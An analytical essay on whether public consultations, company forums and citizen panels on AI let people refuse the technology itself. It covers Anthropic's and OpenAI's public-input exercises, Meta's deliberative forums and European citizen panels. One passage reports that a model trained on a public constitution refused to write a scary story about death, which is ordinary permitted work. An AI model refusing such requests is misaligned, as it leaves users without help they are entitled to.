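Designers face the same criticism as governments. Participatory design, in which the people who will use or live with a technology help to design it, began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers wanted more control over new machines. Pandey and Saxena stress that trade unions gave those workers power that did not depend on the employer's goodwill. They argue that much of that power disappeared when American researchers turned the practice into a design method.

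Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that most participatory projects assume AI is inevitable, a belief he calls "AI realism". He cites a 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues of 80 such projects, of which only ten involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose and only three involved them throughout. In most of the others, people could improve a system but had no say in what it was for. The review covered design projects, so its figures do not show how often governments leave out the question of whether to use a system at all. The figures may also overstate people's influence in the ten projects, since a person can help define a system's purpose without being able to cancel it.

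Gautam proposes that designers explore solutions without AI alongside those that use it. In Allegheny County, that could have meant asking parents to compare the screening tool with more call screeners or direct payments to families. The comparison would be fair only if the county could legally and practically have spent the money on those alternatives.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), most of whose authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, warns of "participation-washing", in which organisers use participants' voices to reach aims they had already set. It adds that abstaining can itself be a form of participation, citing research on older adults who refused to take part. On this view, the groups that boycotted Canada's consultation were participating in it, but they had to publish a letter to make their refusal known. Officials cannot distinguish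 someone who refuses by quietly staying at home from someone who is content or has never heard of the consultation, so they cannot count such refusals.

After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that officials who repeatedly collect testimony and never respond to it do a separate harm by weakening people's sense that they can act politically. One organiser's remark is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it suggests one reason why opposition at hearings might fade even if people's opinions have not changed.

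### A ballot on data centres in Joliet

In November 2026, residents of Joliet, Illinois, voted on whether the city council should approve the construction of data centres to power AI. Nearly 80 percent voted no, according to reports collected in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). The referendum was advisory, so the council may still approve the construction.

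Joliet's result was typical of that election. Voters in four Illinois townships rejected data centres by at least 74 percent. Across the country, data centres lost 40 of 41 local votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Miller quotes Mother Jones as saying that voters everywhere else had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, which overstates the legal effect of an advisory vote like Joliet's.

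The results also reflect views on where to put data centres more than views on AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters were worried about electricity costs and local control. A resident who uses a chatbot every day can still vote against a data centre near her home because she objects to the location rather than to AI. Ballot measures on data centres are also probably most common where opposition is already strong.

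Even so, Joliet's council has better evidence of local opinion than Detroit's had. Every registered voter could take part, so members can't attribute the result to 30 people who were free that morning. But Joliet's result, though clear, isn't binding, whereas Detroit's opponents were trying to sway a vote that could have denied the police their contract. Binding local votes are not secure either. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have responded to resistance against AI infrastructure by moving to override local review altogether.

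## AI companies that ask the public how models should behave

Joliet's ballot let residents vote against data centers. AI companies have also consulted the public, but mostly about how a model should behave once they have built it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all done this since 2023, and six companies took part in a joint forum on AI agents in November 2025.

| Exercise | What people had to answer or do | Participants |
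|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "What rules should our AI follow?" | 1,002 in the US |
| Meta, 2023 | "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
| Meta, 2024 | "How should AI agents and users interact?" and a question about personalised experiences | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rank four responses to the same prompt | About 1,000 in 19 countries |
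| Meta, 2025 | Rate proposals on what AI glasses may record and who sets the rules | 319 in the US |
| Six companies, 2025 | "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" | 503 in the US and India |

All six exercises took the product as given. But a person can accept a chatbot and still want it never to give advice, or accept AI glasses but object to any that record on their own. Whether to forbid one use is a narrower "whether" question, and some of these exercises allowed such proposals.

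### Anthropic's vote on rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to follow a list of principles that the company calls a constitution. As of 2023, its employees had compiled that list. To find out whether the public could write one, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into AI.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the instructions that participants read. Under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", they were told that the chatbot "will be widely used and might have a significant effect", and that voting would give them a part in decisions at "a leading AI lab". The lab therefore took it as given that some chatbot would be released, and offered participants a say in its rules.

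A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. The organisers added this filter because pilot participants recruited without it had sent in confused or off-topic statements. The filter may also have removed some likely objectors. In Meta's forum the same year, people who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious about what chatbots should do (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024), although the filter here was based on discussing and reading about AI, not on using it.

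Participants voted in Polis, an online tool that presents short statements and lets people agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add a statement of their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 "seed" statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They ranged from "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" to "The AI should be obedient to the user". All 21 begin with "The AI" and describe how an AI should act.

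Pilots run by Huang and colleagues suggest that the seeds influenced the result. Without seeds, people often proposed out-of-scope statements, so the examples evidently taught participants what sort of statement to write. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because only the first few voters were likely to see many of them, but those voters wrote the statements that later voters saw.

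In total, people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people come to 38 each. (Thirty-four is the average per statement.)

### Whether the moderators removed refusals

Only 275 statements remained after moderation, which CIP carried out alone under criteria agreed beforehand. The moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote some so they could be kept. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that statements were also removed if they were technically infeasible or concerned what the product could do rather than the values it should follow.

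These criteria would almost certainly have excluded a statement such as "Nobody should build this chatbot", because a chatbot cannot follow it as a rule. The moderators did remove a statement that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. It limited who could use the product, so it was closer to a refusal of the product than to a rule for how it should behave. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model could not report anything.

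None of the removed statements that the organisers quote opposes building the chatbot, so it is unproven that anyone wrote a statement opposing it. Anthropic published the data from before and after processing, so a researcher could check by searching the roughly 850 removed statements. Most of the government consultations do not allow such a check.

Participants did get to vote on one limited refusal, "AI should not give advice", which passed moderation. If enough of them had agreed with it, they could have ruled out a whole category of use for the chatbot. Too few did, which can happen in a fair vote.

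### From votes to a constitution

Polis clustered participants by their votes and found two groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. For each statement, Huang and colleagues multiplied the share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Such a statement would have narrowly missed inclusion, because the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723.

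The researchers chose that threshold only so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they expected training to work best with a document of familiar length. After they merged similar statements, the public constitution had 75 principles, while Anthropic's had 58 that were longer and more repetitive.

The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a more democratic kind of alignment, but also as "a kind of rule by the majority". The test was far stricter than a majority vote. Even if everyone in the larger group had agreed with a statement, 30 percent of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could have blocked it.

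A strict test makes sense for rules that everyone will have to live with, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a chatbot. Suppose the organisers had allowed the statement "This chatbot should not be released", and 65 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one had agreed. About 60 percent of all participants would then have opposed the release, but the statement would have scored 0.325, too low to be adopted. "This chatbot should be released" would have scored even lower. With neither statement adopted, Anthropic would have done whatever it already planned to do.

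The training method would also have been an obstacle. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and its choices steer the training. The team therefore reworded every public statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". An instruction not to build the chatbot gives the grader no basis for preferring one response to the other.

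### How the public's model differed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

The public's model and the standard model scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings happened, while the standard model replied that it had no view.

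The model trained on the public constitution declined to write a very scary story about death, while the standard model wrote one. The public constitution contains the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." If that principle caused the refusal, ordinary participants stopped a chatbot from writing a horror story, although few of them can have had horror stories in mind when they voted. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so the examples are only suggestive.

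The exercise was an experiment, and Claude still relied on the employees' constitution when Anthropic published the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the exercise a success. In the more guarded joint paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed public input into "organizational or governance decisions", and that their work could do harm by distracting from those decisions or by being mistaken for a suitable way to make them.

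### OpenAI's rankings of responses

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams to try out democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions that the company then ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, with the public's preferences.

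The participants judged responses to prompts without ever reading the document. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people, a third of them in the US, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by preference and explained why. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the responses, and wrote their own.

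OpenAI then had one of its reasoning models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would have produced about 50 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training, which included data on human preferences, rather than from the Model Spec. A person can also sincerely rank four ChatGPT answers while wishing that schools or doctors would not use ChatGPT at all.

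The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the preferences and drafted changes, and separately, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants'.

Suppose a participant had written in every box that OpenAI should withdraw ChatGPT. The automated method would have discarded the idea because it would not change the ranking of four responses. The researcher might have noticed it, but was looking for changes to the Model Spec. The comment would probably have remained only in the dataset OpenAI released.

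People had a better chance of expressing smaller refusals, such as wanting the model not to answer a particular question. The responses they ranked were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions on how to answer. If the model declined in one of them, people could rank that response first, and they could write a criterion such as "should not give a diagnosis".

Proposals that got through then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that the company changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI said its reviewers asked whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably work out what a user intended. It also said participants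 had judged single responses without weighing wider effects, such as children's safety or emotional reliance in the case of erotica.

These are good reasons, and the worry about permissive rules suggests that the declined proposals would have loosened the limits. If so, OpenAI rejected uses that participants wanted, while participants had no vote on the uses it had already decided to offer. OpenAI also did not take the final wording back to participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in it.

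OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the work as an investment in keeping humanity "in control of how AI is used and how AI behavior is shaped". The participants' rankings bear on how AI behavior is shaped, but their only say in how AI is used was over what the model would do when someone asked.

### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta's exercises come closer to a citizen panel. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them with the company using Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The 2023 forum was about how chatbots should engage with people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). A year later, the topic was how AI agents should give users "proactive,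 personalized experiences", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

The second phrase is representative of the agenda. A person who wants an agent to act only when told to must first dispute the question.

People who took part in these forums came away warmer towards AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and in every one of them more people said after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The gains ran from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. The American samples nevertheless became gloomier over time. After deliberation, 54.4 percent were positive in 2023 and 47.2 percent in 2025. (The lab puts this fall at 9.7 points, but its own figures give 7.2.)

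Participants in the 2025 forum on AI glasses, whose results Stanford published in June 2026, became more firmly opposed to several of the proposals. This is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion that company forums persuade participants to agree with the company.

| Proposal (shortened) | Support before | Support after | Opposed before | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
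| Glasses choose what to capture, but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The wearer controls processing, and glasses capture only on command | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Governments decide how people use glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |

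The question in the first row is the closest in the forum to a "whether" question, because a company that acted on the result would leave out a feature altogether. Support fell by only about two points, so most of the new opposition came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. It is harder to tell how much of the change was due to the discussions. Stanford surveyed a control group that did not deliberate, but published only that group's starting views, not how they changed.

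Participants rated each proposal separately, so an opponent of AI glasses could reject every one, which a forced choice would not allow. At most 3.4 percent opposed the mildest of the three proposals on capture, so no more than that rejected all three. This figure does not show how many people would rather have no AI glasses, because someone who dreads them has good reason to support the version that records least.

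The list of proposals was also lopsided. For use in public, the forum offered an option with no rules but none that would ban the glasses from public places. People who wanted a ban could at most support government rules, as could people who wanted a light national standard. In workplaces and schools, the large majority for letting the institution decide may include many people who expect their school to forbid the glasses, because participants worried about cheating. The ratings don't separate them from people who expect the glasses to be allowed.

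The capture proposals were also written from the wearer's point of view. They refer to "my environment" and "my involvement", though most people would encounter AI glasses worn by someone else. Participants raised this themselves, and one objected that constant recording would disrespect people who "may not want to be captured". A proposal written from the bystander's point of view, such as "Nobody should record me with AI glasses without asking", would have allowed a comparison between support for bystander consent and support for control by the wearer.

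The forum then had people rate the same proposals for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. It did not offer a future in which the glasses had failed to catch on or towns had banned them. Yet after deliberation, only 35.8 percent of participants agreed that the glasses would improve their ability to do what they wanted in daily life, and 37.1 percent disagreed.

### Who wrote the proposals

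Participants in Meta's forums receive proposals in the briefing material, with arguments for and against, whereas Anthropic's voters wrote most of their own. For the glasses forum, an advisory committee vetted that material, but the lab does not name the people who wrote the proposals. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, says it designed and delivered the 2023 forum on chatbots.

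The small groups met by video on an automated platform that managed turns to speak and moved people through the agenda. Anyone could have said that Meta should not sell the glasses, and the group might have turned the remark into a question for the experts, the only part of the agenda that participants wrote. The remark would have been in the transcript, but the results would have had no figure for it because it matched none of the proposals. One in five participants agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", although 87 percent found the event valuable.

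The six companies in the forum on AI agents were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. An early announcement, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, said they would gather feedback on "complex questions the AI industry is considering while developing AI agents". The agenda therefore started from the industry's questions. Outside groups, including CIP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, checked the briefing material for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. These checks could correct a slanted description of agents but would not add a missing option to the agenda.

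Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that people supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to these tasks with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

Like the British figures on concern about care robots, "caution" about medical agents doesn't show how many people want no such agents at all. The guiding questions asked where people saw the most value in agents, but not where they saw none. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join another forum in 2026 with a wider scope.

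### Decisions a company is prepared to share

Companies can defend narrow questions by arguing that they should consult only on decisions they are prepared to share. If a firm has already decided to sell a product, asking the public whether to sell it would waste people's time and mislead them about their influence. The British government's consultation principles are based on the same idea. A company may also know things about a release that participants in a weekend forum cannot take in, such as the results of confidential safety tests.

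The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gives a different reason, which does not depend on what companies will concede. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that "deployment is happening right now", so somebody is already deciding how much freedom agents get. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* adds that these choices "are being made by default". If public refusal would stop nothing, advice on safeguards may protect people better than protest would. Meta also presents its forums as a service to others. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company publishes results so that other firms, researchers and governments can use them.

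Critics reply that these exercises lend legitimacy to decisions the public never saw. Chwalisz makes this point in complaining about who controls the agenda, and Birhane and colleagues make it in warning about participation-washing. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purposes and outcomes of such projects at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says a key goal is greater legitimacy for the way it shapes its models. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, said of the forum on agents that "we're building trust", and that trust is worth money to a company whether or not the public was asked if the agents should exist.

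None of the exercises measured the alleged effect on readers and customers. A simple survey could test for it by telling a random half of respondents that a company had consulted the public on how its chatbot should behave, then asking all respondents whether the company had been entitled to release it. If those told about the consultation were more likely to say yes, the consultation would have increased approval for a decision outside its scope.

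One weakness in the companies' defence is that none of these exercises handed over a decision. OpenAI asked about erotica and then kept its policy. Meta can still build glasses that record by themselves, even though 73 percent oppose them. In the months after the 2023 forum, Democracy Technologies reported that Meta called its commitment "very real" but was still working out how to bring such input into its system. A company could ask the public about releasing a product on the same terms as it asks about a feature, because it would keep the final decision on both. Disagreeing with the answer would be riskier for the company on a release, because many more customers would notice if it published a majority against selling the product and sold it anyway than if it overruled the public on the wording of a political reply.

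## Citizen panels on AI and the remit they are given

Members of a citizen panel write their own proposals, unlike participants in Meta's forums, who rated proposals that other people had written. Panels should therefore be the most likely to produce answers that the sponsor did not think of. Yet none of three panels that public bodies or charities backed in 2023 and 2024 recommended that a country, or even a single public service, do without the technology the panel was discussing. There is some evidence that the members did not want to recommend this, and some that the organisers made it hard to propose.

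### What three panels had to answer

The first panel dealt with a subject related to AI, virtual worlds, which are online spaces that people enter as avatars or through headsets. Petit and Oleart (2026) compare it with a Belgian panel on AI in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They attended every session of both panels, which the consultancy Missions Publiques helped to run.

| Panel | Sponsor | Task | Members | Length | Output |
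|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worlds, EU, 2023 | European Commission | Say which "vision, principles, and actions should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds" | 140 | Three weekends | 23 recommendations |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | Connected by Data, with charities and research bodies | Give a "verdict on AI" and recommendations | 11 | One week | 7 recommendations |
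| AI, Belgium, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | Answer three questions about AI in Europe | 60 | Three weekends | 9 key messages |

The Commission worded its question as if the development of virtual worlds were settled. A panel member who thought Europe should not develop them could say so only by disputing the question's premise.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) lists the questions put to the Belgian panel. The organisers asked for the panel's view "on the further evolution and development of artificial intelligence in Europe", what the risks and opportunities were, and what European political and private players should "focus on over the next five years". Petit and Oleart argue that contesting the development of AI "fell outside the scope of the panel". That seems too strong, because a member could have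 answered the first question by saying that development should stop, although nobody asked members whether it should.

The British panel had the most open task of the three, because it was asked for a verdict, which could be unfavourable. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes this verdict as a public report with recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. The supporters included the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), an announcement by the panel's facilitator, Hopkins Van Mil.

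### From the draw to the vote

Organisers start by drawing potential panel members at random. For the virtual worlds panel, recruiters mostly dialled random telephone numbers, and on average 4.46 percent of the people they reached accepted, according to the European Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023). The Belgian organisers wrote to 16,200 people, of whom 1,170 signed up. From these, the organisers chose 60 who matched the population on traits such as language, region and social background, with extra places for young people.

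Neither set of organisers selected members to balance opinions of AI. People who dislike AI might refuse to spend three weekends on it, or might be especially keen to come. The Belgian members filled in a questionnaire at the start. On a scale of 1 to 5, they averaged 4.9 for agreement that AI has many useful applications, but only 2.6 for trust in AI. A panel that starts with those opinions is unlikely to demand a general ban, whatever question it is asked.

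Consultants and two Commission departments drafted the remit for the citizen panel on virtual worlds, and one of those departments was preparing the EU's policy on the subject. Commission staff and contractors also made up the committee that ran the panel, so it did not meet the standard, described by Chwalisz, that an arm's-length team should have the final say over the process. According to Petit and Oleart, Missions Publiques had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology. In Belgium, the foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) chose the theme itself because AI had become "an extremely hot topic".

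The briefing can narrow the range of answers further, even if everything in it is true. The Commission gave members an information kit whose first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually when shopping online. Members visited an exhibition of virtual and augmented reality and held their second session inside a virtual world, so even those who wanted to avoid virtual worlds had to enter one to take part. In an early exercise, they made collages of a good and a bad version of European virtual worlds in 2050, both based on the assumption that Europe would have virtual worlds by then.

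The Belgian organisers gave members no introductory reading because they wanted them to start from their own thoughts. Instead, members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications. A demonstration shows people what an AI tool can do for a hospital, but they have to imagine what the hospital could do with more nurses.

Witnesses are the main source of information once a panel is under way. According to Petit and Oleart, a Renault manager spoke at the virtual worlds panel and the organisers showed the company's promotional video, with no critical speaker for balance. More than 40 experts addressed the Belgian panel, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing.

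Petit and Oleart also report that the Belgian organisers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the panel, because members had been so critical of AI in the early sessions. Organisers should correct one-sided evidence, but by this account no expert had attacked AI directly, so the organisers were correcting the members' opinions. This is the best evidence that anyone steered a panel away from rejecting AI, though it comes from two observers who are openly critical of such panels. The two also saw a moderator cut off a member who asked why the session on defence had mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in war.

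Members then draft in small groups. The virtual worlds panel had 12 groups, each with its own topic, such as digital identity, connectivity or "supporting innovation & development". None of the topics covered where virtual worlds should not be used. A member who wanted to propose such limits would have had to persuade a group working on something else before the idea could reach the full panel.

At the end of the virtual worlds panel, members scored each recommendation from 1 to 6 by secret ballot, and the Commission published the averages. These ranged from 4.1, for using AI to help police virtual worlds, to 5.5, for training teachers. Averages can hide opposition, because a recommendation averages 5.0 whether every member gives it 5 or four-fifths give it 6 and the rest give it 1. The Belgian method showed opposition more clearly. Members voted on whether to include each message in the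 report, and the organisers printed the reasons of several who objected or abstained.

### How far members went beyond the question

The virtual worlds panel came closest to a refusal in one of its eight principles, which makes using virtual worlds a free choice "without disadvantages for those who are not participating". Taken seriously, this would require a job centre that moved its interviews into a virtual world to keep an ordinary office open for everyone who preferred it. Recommendation 20 applied the same idea to platforms for citizens, where people should be free to stay away "without the risk of exclusion".

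The European Commission listed five recommendations that its new policy on virtual worlds addressed, including one on financial support for developing virtual worlds and one on making the EU a pioneer in them. It did not list Recommendation 20, although members had scored it higher than the one on financial support (4.9 against 4.8).

The Belgian members did discuss bans. They wrote that students should learn that AI is optional, and that it should be "neither banned nor made compulsory". They also suggested an EU rule to deter "useless applications". Every use of AI would be assessed, and suppliers whose products failed would be fined. A regulator applying that rule would have to judge whether each product was worth having.

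The panel members disagreed most sharply with official policy over deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. They were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low-risk, and they wanted them classed as high-risk. Negotiators had agreed on the Act two months before the panel first met, so the request came too late to influence it. In a statement carried by Press Club, the Belgian presidency, which had just helped to conclude the Act, acknowledged "some distance" between the Act and the members' concerns, especially on deepfakes and the environment.

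Petit and Oleart call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers used citizens to make existing policy appear to have public support. Their account of the sessions supports this charge better than their reading of the results. They count one recommendation on virtual worlds that mentions penalties for companies and one that mentions binding legislation, but the published text contains more. Recommendation 19 asks for sanctions on service providers that break rules on digital identity, and recommendation 17 asks for an EU legal act on personal data. Panel members accepted that companies would build virtual worlds, but they were less friendly to those companies than Petit and Oleart suggest.

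The British panel is a useful check on how much the remit matters, because its members could give any verdict they liked. They spent the week at the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists their recommendations:

- a global governing body for AI
- a system of governance in the UK with citizens at its centre
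- efforts to raise awareness of AI across society
- training for "a world of work alongside AI"
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on
- a shared vision of AI that balances human needs
- transparency at all times, for example through a "black box" record that companies would open when something went wrong

Members said they had been glad to hear at the week's events that "not everyone thinks this is a good idea", but they did not take that view themselves. An open task was evidently not enough to make them refuse. But the panel had only eleven members, too few to say much about the public, and no authority had asked for their verdict.

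Two newer panels also focused on conditions for using AI. An Irish patients' organisation convened a 24-person jury on AI in healthcare in late 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations, asked for strong legislation and called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland". In Switzerland, 40 people chosen by lot met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. The organiser introduced the subject in two ways. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* asks what role "we want it to play", which allows the answer "none". EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* asks how ready people are to adopt AI and under what conditions, which does not allow that answer.

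### Calls for a ban around Canada's youth forums

Some members of the public called outright for a ban when commenting on the recommendations of one set of panels. From November 2025 to April 2026, the Gen(Z)AI project held forums for people aged 17 to 23 in Toronto, Montréal, Vancouver and Halifax. A university centre, the AI institute Mila and a dialogue project ran the forums to develop recommendations for Canada's national AI strategy. The organisers then posted the recommendations online for anyone in Canada to rate and comment on. The *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* covers 4,364 online participants and 5,931 comments.

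The Montréal forum recommended that platforms label AI-generated content and let users filter it out. Online, 96 percent of 575 people agreed. The organisers also asked how the recommendation could be improved. Although this question did not ask whether generative AI should be available to the public, 17 percent of the 277 comments, or about 47, called for banning or severely restricting public access to it.

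Only about 23 people did not agree with the recommendation. Unless a large share of those who wrote the 47 comments skipped the rating, many of them must have supported labels while wanting something much stronger. In the invented town, opponents of the system were counted as supporters of strict rules, and the same seems to have happened here with real respondents.

Commenters responded similarly to a recommendation to fund teaching about AI. In a fifth of the 112 comments on it, the writer wanted to discourage people from using AI rather than teach them how to use it.

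The analysts gave these views a category and mentioned them in the executive summary. Canada's industry department had far more answers to summarise and never reported that anyone wanted to do without AI. But the category "ban or severely restrict" combines people who want no generative AI with people who would let trained professionals use it, so the number who wanted a complete ban is unknown. The participants were also self-selected, and many probably joined after seeing the project's social media campaign. Their comments don't show that the forum members wanted a ban.

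### Nesta's trial of a government tool

The British foundation Nesta asked the public about one AI tool, which made refusal a more practical option than it was for panels on AI as a whole. A team inside the government built the tool, Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations into themes. Policymakers decide which themes to use. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 sessions in May and June 2025 with 144 people, whom a recruitment agency had selected to broadly reflect the population. Each session lasted about three and a half hours and included videos, discussion and voting.

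The videos presented five benefits: lower cost and faster results, more time for staff, fewer human errors, consistency, and less human bias. They also presented seven risks: unfair outcomes, inaccuracy, loss of privacy, unexplained results, deterioration over time, deliberate manipulation, and environmental harm.

| Question or statement | Positive or agree | Neutral | Negative or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
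| Feeling about the tool's use in public services | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| I value its benefits | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| I am comfortable with its level of risk | 42% | 24% | 34% |
| Its benefits outweigh its risks | 45% | 26% | 28% |
| It will benefit the public service | 67% | 22% | 10% |

Nesta says that groups voted on whether the tool "should be used, and under what conditions". But the published questions all use five-point scales, and none offers the answer "do not use it". About 26 people felt negative about the tool, but the figures don't show how many of them would have stopped it. One participant said the current checks "aren't up to scratch" but would feel differently if the team fixed them. The scale gave participants no way to answer that the tool should not be used until that happened.

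Participants also chose up to three safeguards that mattered most to them, and 85 percent chose human oversight. Everyone picked at least one, including any who did not want Consult, so some of the 85 percent might reject it even if a human checked its work.

The tool's developer, Nesta's staff and an AI expert reviewed the scripts for the videos about the tool. A developer can correct technical mistakes but may be slow to notice a risk in its own design. The list of risks omitted the most important one for a consultation, that policymakers who choose the themes can leave out the theme "do not do this". The videos instead presented reduced human bias as a benefit.

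The developers accepted the recommendations, which included better protection against manipulation and trying models from companies other than OpenAI. They had already analysed a consultation with the tool but were still testing it before a wider roll-out, so a negative verdict could still have changed their plans. Judging by the ratings, most participants would probably have let the developers continue, but they were not asked directly.

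### Whether discussion corrects a slanted question

Panel members have days to notice that an answer is missing, while people in a survey have a few seconds. Calvert and Warren, whose work Petit and Oleart cite, suggested in 2014 that panels might overcome framing effects, in which the way an issue is presented influences people's opinions about it. This is plausible when members arrive with different ways of seeing an issue and challenge each other, but less so when the organisers give them all the same question, briefing and speakers, because then they share the frame.

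The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the panel.

| Statement, scored from 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The organisers took these large changes as confirmation that panels transform their members. Members may have lost unfounded fears as they learned more, but the "re-balanced" choice of speakers in the last session could also have produced some of the change. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the two effects. In Nesta's sessions, the share of people who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly also rose, from 34 to 45 percent. Neither result tests whether discussion weakens the effect of the question, because everyone was asked the same question.

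Nesta's format would suit such a test. Nine groups of eight people could discuss "How should the government use Consult?" and nine others "Should the government use Consult, and if so, how?" Everyone would vote before and after the discussion on a ballot that included "do not use it". If the two sets of groups differed at first and then converged, discussion would have weakened the effect of the question. With only 72 people discussing each question, a gap of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and that margin would be wider in practice because people in the same group influence each other. A convincing test would need several times as many groups.

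### Wide remits and vague answers

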